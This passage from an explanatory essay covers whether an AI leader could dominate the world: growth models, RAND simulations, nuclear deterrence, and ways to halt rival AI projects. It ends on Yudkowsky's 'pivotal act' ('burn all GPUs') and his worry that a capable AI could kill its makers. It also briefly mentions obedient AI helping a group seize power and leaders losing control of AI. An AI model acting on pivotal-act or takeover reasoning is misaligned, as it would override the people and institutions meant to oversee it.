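The sales would be very profitable because AI needs resources that other countries have. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to use German factories to build new kinds of robots. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so most of the new robots would be too, and they would build the next generation there. If several American AI companies competed for the German business, the German firms might keep most of the gains. A single American supplier could charge much more, but the German government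 could still tax the machines because they would be in Germany.

Kokotajlo replied that diffusion would be weak because neither spying nor reverse engineering would keep pace with research. If the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to copy a product, which would be obsolete by then. He thought that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He also pointed out that European colonisers had built plenty of factories on foreign soil without making the local people powerful.

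Davidson objected that copying should speed up as much as inventing does, since copiers can use AI too and start with more clues. But Kokotajlo was thinking of a follower with only human engineers or much worse AI, while Davidson was thinking of one with AI nearly as good as the leader's. Davidson then accepted that if AI research accelerated very sharply, a follower six months behind might copy too slowly to keep up. But he expected the acceleration to level off, after which others would soon have equally good AI and could catch up while the world was still building robots and factories. Kokotajlo expected the acceleration in AI research to overlap with this building, so that the leader would already have most of the useful factories by the time others had equally good AI.

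Much of this disagreement depends on how long copying takes compared with how long the economy takes to double. If followers copy everything after six months and output doubles once a year, the leader's economy is only about 1.4 times as large as it would be without its head start. If output doubles every month, six months allows six doublings, which makes it 64 times as large. Fast growth helps the leader only if copying doesn't speed up too. Nobody knows whether it would, but most countries today can rent or download nearly the best AI, which puts them closer to Davidson's case.

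### Allies, space and single companies

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would also give its members a reason to distrust each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody form a bloc in the first place. He finds two replies convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, and a single country's government can stop its regions from breaking away.

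The second reply does not help an alliance. By Davidson's figures, the United States would have 25 of the alliance's 50.5 points, so a small further gain would let it outgrow its allies too. The allies would need some assurance against this before giving up their trade with everyone else.

Overall, he thinks the leading country or bloc probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. A small group that had seized power in the United States might make that effort, using obedient AI systems to control trade. An American-led alliance might also do so by extending its current limits on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries, and China could lead a similar bloc.

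Resources in space might make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have vastly more energy than anyone on Earth. Davidson expects that without those resources, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. A country that had 90 percent of world output when space became accessible, and took 90 percent of the solar system's resources, would keep that share. It is less clear that a country with 60 percent of output could take nearly all of the resources. The others would know what was at stake and might insist on their 40 percent, unless being first gave the leader an overwhelming advantage or the leader could convince them that it would respect their independence.

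Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though he still finds it surprisingly plausible that one could. A company is better coordinated, so it could more easily refuse trades that would help its rivals catch up. But it would need most of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital, which he values at about $400 trillion. If it acquired $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before another company matched its AI, the capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in time. He estimates that capital would double once a year just after AGI, so the company would need more than eight years. After discussion, he decided that his calculation should have started later, when AI research had already accelerated, and raised his estimate of the company's chances. He still expected it to fail, even if no government stepped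 in.

### RAND's model of a widening gap

Unlike Davidson's formula, Tobias Sytsma's model for RAND includes diffusion, so it can be used to study how strong diffusion has to be to keep a lead from growing into dominance. Sytsma compares a leading bloc with a follower and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology (x), how widely their economies use AI (z), and the hardware that runs it (h). Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs, so zero means equality and doubling a gap squares the ratio. If the gap doubles twice, a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold.

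The leader begins with a temporary head start in all three. After that has faded, the gaps change each year according to three equations:

- change in x = λx·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)
- change in z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h), where the last term applies only if z is larger than h
- change in h = μ·y + λh·h

The remaining gap, y, is in income per head, and depends on the other gaps and on how much capital each bloc has. If λx is negative, the follower is catching up in technology, mainly by copying. A value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. If λx is positive, better technology directly speeds up the leader's further progress, as in an intelligence explosion. λz and λh describe how fast the gaps in use and hardware close. β is the strength of learning from use, ρ is the strength of the effect of better technology on use, and μ is the rate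 at which extra income turns into extra hardware. The term with τ slows the spread of AI when hardware runs short.

When hardware is plentiful, the gaps in technology and use shrink only if λx + λz is negative and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ. This is because a technology lead of one unit supports a lead in use of ρ divided by the size of λz, and that lead in use adds β times as much to the technology lead each year. Diffusion removes an amount equal to the size of λx each year, so the gap widens if the lead in use adds more than diffusion removes.

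Sytsma gives illustrative values for different views of AI. In his "scaling wall" case, AI progress stalls and followers catch up quickly. He sets λx and λz to −0.25, β to 0.05 and ρ to 0.1. The gap closes because the product of the feedback terms (0.005) is smaller than the product of the catch-up terms (0.0625). Each unit of technology lead supports 0.4 units of lead in use, which add 0.02 a year to the technology lead, while diffusion removes 0.25 a year.

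In the "development flywheel" case, followers catch up almost as quickly, with λx and λz at −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. λxλz is now 0.04 and βρ is 0.81. One unit of technology lead supports 4.5 units of lead in use, which would add about 4 units a year to the technology lead while diffusion took away 0.2. With plentiful hardware, the logarithmic gap would eventually double every year. This requires each new use of AI to produce a great deal of useful experience and each improvement to lead to much wider use, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

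A shortage of hardware slows the flywheel, because a leader can't learn from AI that it has no chips to run. The shortage doesn't always stop the flywheel, because a richer leader can buy more hardware, learn more from using it and become richer still. If investment adjusts quickly, the gap widens during a shortage when β × μ exceeds λx × (λh + μ). With Sytsma's flywheel values, the two sides are 0.09 and 0.02, so the gap still grows, but its logarithm takes about four and a half years to double instead of one year. In the scaling wall case, the gap closes whether or not hardware is short.

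### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, let capital investment respond either quickly or slowly, and ran 500 simulations for each combination. He fixed capital's share of income at 0.3 and drew the other values at random from ranges, with every value in a range equally likely. He looked at the gap in income per head after 20 years.

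About half of the runs, 2,024 in all, reached a hundredfold gap. The share ranged from 39 percent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62 percent, with a two-year head start and fast investment. In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs were converging. In the rest, the gap was unstable but had not become extreme, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged, because the feedbacks determine whether a gap grows and the head start affects only its initial size.

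For a hundredfold income gap to open in 20 years, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. With that gap, if the two blocs had equal populations and the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of the leader's hardware spending.

Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive λx, meaning that some form of intelligence explosion occurred. In 80 of the others, the leader reinvested its income in hardware, but this cycle worked without a hardware shortage in only two runs. Runs with a positive λx took about ten years on average to reach the gap, and the others generally took longer.

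### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do. He took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, went back to when the gap was fivefold, and changed the values to represent two kinds of policy. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its building of hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

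| Policy, starting at a fivefold gap | Runs kept below a hundredfold gap, with an intelligence explosion | Runs kept below a hundredfold gap, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it still delayed the gap. Medium denial delayed it by about a year on average with an intelligence explosion and about five years without one. Starting earlier helped most when there was an intelligence explosion. In that case, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps if it began early, but its effect fell quickly as the follower waited.

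RAND concludes from this that the timing of a policy may matter more than its strength. The results support this conclusion less clearly when there is no intelligence explosion. In that case, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, while switching from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap tripled the share of successes. This part of the test also rests on only about 80 runs.

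Denial does poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because the assumed policies are mild. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.5. A policy that took away most of the leader's computing power might do much more. But a follower would need some control over the chip supply to do that, and Sytsma doesn't ask whether a country with a fifth of the leader's income per head would have that control, or what the policy would cost it.

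### Why half the runs is not a fifty percent chance

The share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap depends on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the values, above all the range for λx, so it is not the probability that such a gap will occur. In this model, any positive λx makes the gap grow, whatever the other values are. Sytsma's range for λx goes from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5 percent of it is positive, so the choice of range ensured that about that share of the runs would diverge.

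The top of the range comes from a chain of estimates. Software progress in AI currently adds about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, or a doubling every six months. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this progress four times faster, that half of software progress matters for the wider quality of technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a lasting gap after the follower has copied what it can. Multiplying the extra speed by these two fractions, which are both assumptions, gives about 0.5. If a tenth of the extra speed remained instead of a quarter, the top would be about 0.2, and only about 41 percent of the range would be positive.

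About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs probably had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, nearly four in five, reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so did, about one in twenty. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to the model for someone who thinks a lasting intelligence explosion very unlikely, and the higher figure is better for someone who expects one. The overall share of one half is mostly an average of the two, weighted by proportions that Sytsma chose.

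The other end of the range is also questionable. At −0.30, the fastest diffusion Sytsma allows, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve. He based this figure on how quickly the value of research fades across the economy. Copying may be faster in AI, since open models have been matching closed ones within months, but an economy needs much more than a good model to catch up.

Sytsma tested some other choices and found they mattered little. For example, lowering the threshold from a hundredfold gap to a fiftyfold one raises the share of runs that meet it by about one percentage point. He also assumes that diffusion stays equally strong however large the gap becomes. If followers copied faster when there was more to copy, he notes, the gap would tend to settle at a very large but finite size instead of growing without limit.

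In the main model, AI can fully replace human labour in every kind of work. If some work still needs people, wider use of AI adds less to output until AI does most of the work, so the gap in AI use has less effect on income. Sytsma shows that this would change when and how economic dominance arose, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it. The think tank CNAS (2026) also argues that AGI brings power only where it can do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that in some cases it may not be possible to convert AGI into power at all.

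Sytsma also assumes that AI does what its operators intend. A leader with unreliable systems might have to use them less, which would weaken the flywheel, or might lose control of them. His results therefore apply only to a world that has already avoided the accidents that a halt is supposed to prevent.

### Outgrowing a rival does not stop it

RAND cautions that economic dominance doesn't by itself enable a leader to compel anyone by force. It also may not end a period of risk by stopping rival projects, because a country can fall far behind in relative terms while getting richer. In the example of the economies of 60 and 40, the smaller economy's share drops from 40 percent to 2 percent, but its output nearly triples. If it could afford an AI project at the start, it can still afford one at the end, when the project will probably cost less.

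The timing is also unfavourable. Even with an intelligence explosion, the runs that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to do so, while the leading AI projects are now months apart. A rival would have years to build a dangerous system before the leader's wealth became overwhelming. The much faster growth that Kokotajlo expects would shorten that time. Without it, the leader would have to hold its rivals back from the start, while its economy was still of ordinary size.

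## Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

A leader that had outgrown all its rivals would still face their nuclear weapons. The American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani (2025) point out in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that Washington struggles to coerce either country. The main reason is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A country can have this capability with fewer warheads than its enemy. If it could lose 290 out of 300 warheads and still destroy several cities with the other ten, attacking it would be a disaster for the attacker.

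The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons doesn't protect a country from every kind of pressure. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends more on how much each side cares and how much risk it will take than on which side is stronger. A country that leads in AI might therefore win concessions on trade, but not on a rival's territory or the survival of its government.

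### How a second strike could fail

An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". Missile silos are easy to find but hard to destroy, while submarines and truck-mounted missiles are hard to find but easy to destroy once found. Most of the large nuclear powers use a mixture, so that a single breakthrough wouldn't expose the whole arsenal. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers, and Russia and China have truck-mounted missiles as well. Britain relies on submarines alone.

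The attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. Some Chinese, Russian and American bunkers lie at least 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

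If the target still launched some missiles, the attacker could try to shoot them down. It would have less than 30 minutes to track warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them. According to Winter-Levy, a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles could cost the United States about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and it would not stop Russia's.

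Finally, the rival's leaders might be able to retaliate but decide not to. If an attack destroyed most of their weapons but spared most of their cities, they might hold back for fear that the attacker would destroy the cities next. A country can reduce doubt about whether it would retaliate by handing some of the decision to machines. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives this as one reason to think that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

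### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would defeat all of these protections. His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers, but its weapons and sensors were 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

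He thinks that billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence might then give as much military advantage as the coalition's lead over Iraq did. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. There might also be weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

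The Gulf War is good evidence that a force with better technology can defeat a large conventional army with few losses of its own, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition could tolerate missing some of Iraq's forces because those forces couldn't destroy Washington or London. Iraq kept firing Scud missiles from mobile launchers that coalition aircraft had great trouble finding. The coalition also wanted only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and it left the Iraqi government in power. Threatening a nuclear state's survival would give that state much more reason to use every weapon it had.

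Aschenbrenner's other example has the same weakness. He says that Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of about 300 missiles fired by Iran. That was a great success against conventional weapons, but in a nuclear attack of the same size, a 1 percent failure rate would let through about three warheads, which could destroy three cities.

### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has the same probability of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is that probability raised to the 300th power.

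| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Missile defence greatly improves the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation. If the first strike destroys 99 percent of the warheads and the defences stop nine out of ten of the rest, one warhead in a thousand gets through, and that chance rises from 5 percent to 74 percent. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, therefore treats missile defence as what makes the plan viable. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.

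In practice, whether one warhead survives would not be independent of whether others do. Many warheads share a submarine, and one error in the attacker's software could cause it to miss dozens of launchers. At the extreme, suppose an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying all 300 warheads and a 1 percent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still three, but the chance that none survives rises from 5 percent to 99 percent. If the 300 warheads are instead spread evenly over 15 submarines, and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of sinking each, the chance of complete success is 86 percent, but any failure leaves at least 20 warheads.

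Shared failures can therefore make a perfect strike more likely and an imperfect one far worse. They also limit how confident an attacker can be. Suppose its planners calculate that each warhead is 99.99 percent reliable, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival has a decoy their software can't recognise. The chance of a perfect strike is then about 87 percent, and no improvement in the missiles can raise it above 90 percent.

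An attacker couldn't find out beforehand whether its plan would work. It could test a sensor or a missile, but it would need about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the device fails less than once in a thousand uses. It would also have to run many of those tests on its own imitation of the rival's forces, which would leave out whatever its spies had missed. Winter-Levy notes that testing malicious software on a rival's real command network could look like the start of an attack. AI could run far more simulations than people can, but a simulation can't include a decoy the attacker doesn't know about.

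Strategists disagree about whether a first strike would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons to be useful. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be of little use, since the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. American governments have long taken a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. If that is right, AI could strengthen a country's threats long before it made it possible to destroy a rival's whole arsenal. But a government would probably accept the loss of even two cities only if the alternative seemed terrible, and a rival's AI project might not seem terrible enough.

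### Hiding and finding

AI seems well suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and software trained to recognise launchers could greatly reduce the area they have to search. Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar, the oceans are enormous and getting noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensors, but somebody would still have to put the sensors in the water, including in places where an enemy could remove them.

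The side hiding its nuclear weapons also has many cheap countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention nets over roads, decoys, jamming, faster trucks and launchers that send fewer signals. A country can keep its submarines close to home, where its own forces can protect them. It can also use AI to feed false information into the channels its rival watches. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may improve deception enough to act as a "fog of war machine". If so, an attacker might see far more without being any more certain of what it was seeing.

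The defender can take these measures without AI as good as the attacker's, but must take them in time. Winter-Levy described a period between the 1960s and the 1980s when the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and the US Navy became good at tracking them. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. A country's ability to strike back can therefore weaken greatly for years. But the United States never attacked, and Winter-Levy doubts it ever came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

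Several assessments conclude that AI will probably not end deterrence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect second-strike capabilities to survive, though they make an exception for very rapid AI progress. The political scientist James Fearon is more definite in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence, because the tasks are too complex, nobody can test them in real conditions, and the defender has too many ways to respond. In his view, even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

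Fearon's argument is strong if a first strike has to be perfect. It is weaker if the leader could accept some damage or the rival had failed to prepare. It also can't rule out a discovery that makes hiding nuclear weapons much harder, though a state would have to be very sure of such a discovery before it risked its cities.

### Could AI make missile defence cheap?

Pimpale thinks the obstacle to missile defense is cost, and that strategists have mistaken it for a physical limit. His argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building missiles wins the competition. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the country building interceptors would win instead.

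However, a fall in price from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale himself forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. The defence would still be more expensive in practice, because it has to fire several interceptors at each warhead. Pimpale estimates that current American interceptors are 55 percent reliable. If their failures were independent, the defence would need nine interceptors to stop one warhead with 99.9 percent reliability, or 2,700 for 300 warheads, and the United States has 44. If each warhead travelled with nine decoys that the defence couldn't tell apart from it, the defence would need 27,000 interceptors.

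Even the tenfold reduction is hard to get from AI that does only office work. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, sales and administration 21 to 22 percent, and making and launching the products the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the work in those first two categories for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, production and launch costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

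Production costs could fall because production includes a lot of engineering and paperwork, and parts get cheaper too. A satellite's star tracker, which works out the direction the satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and testing, and the maker has to recover that cost from a small number of sales. Pimpale expects larger savings in defence, where security clearances and documentation raise the price of labour. Robots that could do the physical work would reduce costs further, but his forecast doesn't require them.

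Pimpale's argument also holds only if the rival's costs stay high. If the rival's AI is only months behind, its missiles, decoys and submarines get cheaper at nearly the same rate. He expects Russia to depend on foreign open models several years behind the best, so the argument applies better to Russia than to China. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt such a strike, and that an attacker might also have to deal with the arsenals of the target's allies.

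Pimpale also draws on Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who have argued that nuclear forces are more vulnerable than most people assume. In 2006, they described how an American counterforce strike might work, though Pimpale considers several of their assumptions optimistic. In 2017, they found that missiles had become far more accurate since the Cold War. Greater accuracy allows smaller warheads, and Pimpale concludes that a future strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. This would weaken one of the main moral objections to a first strike, but the attacker's own cities would still be exposed to retaliation if the strike failed.

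### From better AI to a stronger military

In testimony to the US Senate, Jim Mitre of RAND drew on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd to describe two ways that AGI could change the balance of power (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). One is a "wonder weapon" that suddenly gives its first owner a decisive advantage. His example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't retaliate in kind. Such a weapon would be extremely useful for disabling data centres, but it wouldn't stop the victim from launching nuclear missiles unless it could also reach the launch systems.

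The other way is a gradual shift as armed forces adopt AGI throughout their work. Drawing on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Mitre told the senators that adopting a military technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, for example, but Germany made much better use of tanks in 1940. An army has to buy a new technology in quantity, train people to use it and change its plans, and a rival can catch up in the meantime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers.

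Those who expect a decisive advantage reply that AI would shorten these delays, because it could design the weapons, write the training manuals and eventually run the factories. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to multiply until the leader can overwhelm its rivals with numbers. This is reasonable, since past armies had to wait for human engineers and factory workers. But, as in AI research, the steps that AI can't speed up would still take time. If a missile-defence programme needed six years of design and administration and four years of building and testing, it would still take four years even if AI did the design and administration instantly. Pimpale recognises the same limit and estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to become able to disarm a rival.

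Current leads are much shorter than that. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and both sides need three years to turn the same AI into the same weapons. The leader would have only seven months with the weapons before its rival had them too. The rival could also use its three years to add decoys and launchers, which take less time to build than a missile shield. The leader would do better if its lead grew during that time, or if the rival lacked the factories to build the same weapons.

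Some uses of AI would need much less construction. A country could apply better software to images and signals it already collects, and its rivals might not notice, but they would certainly notice tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The fastest and most secret gains are therefore likely to be in finding weapons and breaking into networks, while the ability to intercept surviving missiles would come later and in full view. A leader that wanted to exploit a secret breakthrough might have to attack without missile defenses, trusting that it had found all of its rival's weapons.

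Very rapid AI progress would make such a moment more likely. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI advances produce military advantages faster than the threatened country can adapt. If they do, the leading country may have a temporary opening, but its own generals and officials would also have to adapt quickly enough to use it. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty would believe it and then bet the country on it. The United States didn't use its advantage when it alone had the bomb.

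### Fear of a first strike

A leader's AI can make a rival less secure even if it can't disarm the rival. A 2018 RAND report warned that a modest improvement in tracking missiles might undermine a state's sense of security in a crisis, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*. John Shanahan, a retired American general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. In the collection that includes Fearon's essay, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack to prevent that loss.

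Less drastic responses carry risks too. A country that fears for its command system may let junior officers launch missiles, or require fewer steps to order a launch. Trucks that drive faster to avoid detection have more accidents. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are especially worried about countries with less money and experience in handling nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on withstanding this period rather than on winning the race. They recommend making the AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons US adversaries develop. An arms-control treaty could also limit interceptors or surveillance satellites, but Pimpale doubts that a country with a large lead would sign one, since only its rival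 would gain.

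## How could the leader stop the other projects?

A leader that can't disarm a nuclear rival might still be able to stop its AI project. To end the acute risk period, the leader would have to find and stop every project able to build a dangerous system, and keep them all stopped until people know how to build such systems safely.

Finding every rival project is much harder than finding any one of them. If there are 20 projects and the leader has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each, it has only a 36 percent chance of finding all 20. The number of projects also grows, so a leader that stopped all of today's rivals would still have to deal with new ones. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do the same, and that weaker and weaker actors will follow.

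### Chips and money

One obvious way to stop rivals is to restrict their access to chips, because a large AI project needs huge numbers of them and very few companies can make the best ones. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive testifying to the US Senate, named access to advanced chips as the point he most wanted senators to remember. According to Rodriguez, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models are still only about six and a half months behind American ones.

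Chinese AI companies may be close behind American ones partly because they benefit from distillation, proven American methods and leaked ideas. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this drafting, after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, and estimates that without it the Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind. Ending drafting would therefore roughly double the American lead, but it would not come close to stopping the Chinese companies. A tighter chip embargo would do more, though they would keep the chips they already have and would have a strong reason to make their own.

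A leader could instead buy its rivals or merge with them. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised something similar. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. After a merger, the leader can see everything its former rival was doing. But buying a rival is very expensive. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing expected to exceed $2 trillion. A government probably wouldn't sell its own project. Researchers can also leave and start a new company, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

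Sharing the benefits of AI in return for restraint could work with states as well as companies. A rival might give up its project for reliable access to new medicines, cheap energy or a share of the leader's income. The leader would have to choose carefully what to share, because a rival with access to its best models could easily train its own models on their outputs, which is called distillation. The rival would also have to believe that the leader will keep sharing the benefits when the leader has no competitors left.

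### Force and the threat of it

A leader with better cyber capabilities could break into its rivals' computers and delete their models, or damage the equipment that supplies their data centres with electricity. This takes far less power than winning a war, and the leader might be able to hide its role. But a rival with backup copies could start again once it had working machines, and it would learn from each attack where its defences were weak. The leader would have to keep attacking for as long as it wanted the halt to last. Weaker states could use the same methods against the leader.

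Conquest would let the leader put its own inspectors in every laboratory and chip factory. But it requires more power than the other options, and it is least realistic against the most important rivals because they have nuclear weapons. Under an agreement backed by the leader's strength, other states would consent to inspections because the leader would reward those that stopped their projects and punish those that refused.

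| Method | Finding every project | Stopping them | Keeping them stopped | What the leader needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip control | Finds large buyers, may miss smuggled chips | Slows them, but leaves the chips they have | Until they make their own chips or need fewer | Control of a supply chain that crosses many borders |
| Buying or merging | Finds only projects willing to sell | Yes, for those that sell | Fails if staff leave and start again | Trillions of dollars and official approval |
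| Sharing benefits | Finds only projects that come forward | Yes, if the offer is worth more than racing | While the benefits keep coming | Something rivals want and can't soon make |
| Agreement backed by strength | Depends on inspection | Yes, for those that comply | While the threat and the rewards are believable | A lead that rivals expect to last |
| Sabotage | Finds only what spies can find | Until rivals repair the damage | Only by repeated attacks | Better covert tools than the rivals' defences |
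| Conquest | Good in occupied territory | Yes | While the occupation lasts | The ability to defeat nuclear powers |

None of these methods passes all three tests without either broad consent or overwhelming force. A leader would probably combine several. For example, chip controls could keep the number of capable projects small, an agreement could cover most of those projects, and the leader could reserve sabotage for a state that refused to sign.

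### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky doubts that such measures will be enough without very powerful AI. He argues that the first actors to build AGI must use it for a pivotal act, a single large task that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world".

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, uses the term more broadly for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry reserves the term for large differences so that people can't stretch it to cover whatever they already wanted to work on. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, but raising it from 50 to 51 percent would not, though it would be highly desirable. Until late 2021, researchers sometimes called catastrophes pivotal too.

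An act can be pivotal in Arbital's sense without stopping rival projects. In one example, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In one month, each would have more than 800 years to work on alignment. Rival projects would continue, but the researchers might solve the problem before any of them became dangerous. In Yudkowsky's narrower sense, the act would be pivotal only if the researchers also stopped the rivals.

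His usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs" (the chips that train and run most AI systems). He doesn't advocate it, because tiny machines would have to hunt down chips all over the world, and he thinks it would be needlessly hard to make an AI do this safely. He chose the example because it slightly overestimates the power a real pivotal act would need, and because he expects every act that would work to be too shocking for mainstream politics. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, by asking whether a proposed method could align a system capable of destroying every GPU. He finds that the system is usually either too weak to do this or no longer easy to align.

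The example would not keep the other projects stopped. One reader in the later debate pointed out that every government would treat the team responsible as an enemy, and that countries would rebuild their chip factories and race harder than before. Another agreed that the act would be pivotal only if something also stopped people from making new chips, and suggested machines that stayed in the environment and destroyed any new ones. The first reader replied that people would design chips the machines didn't recognise, and concluded that any real pivotal act would turn the AI team into a world government.

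### Safe or sufficient

A "pivotal weak act" would use an AI too weak to be dangerous to prevent every other AI from destroying the world a year later. Yudkowsky says nobody has named one because none exists. A developer can't stop the other projects without AI, because its rivals don't want to stop and are about as strong. Its AI must therefore do something the developer couldn't have worked out alone, and Yudkowsky thinks an AI able to do that could also kill its makers.

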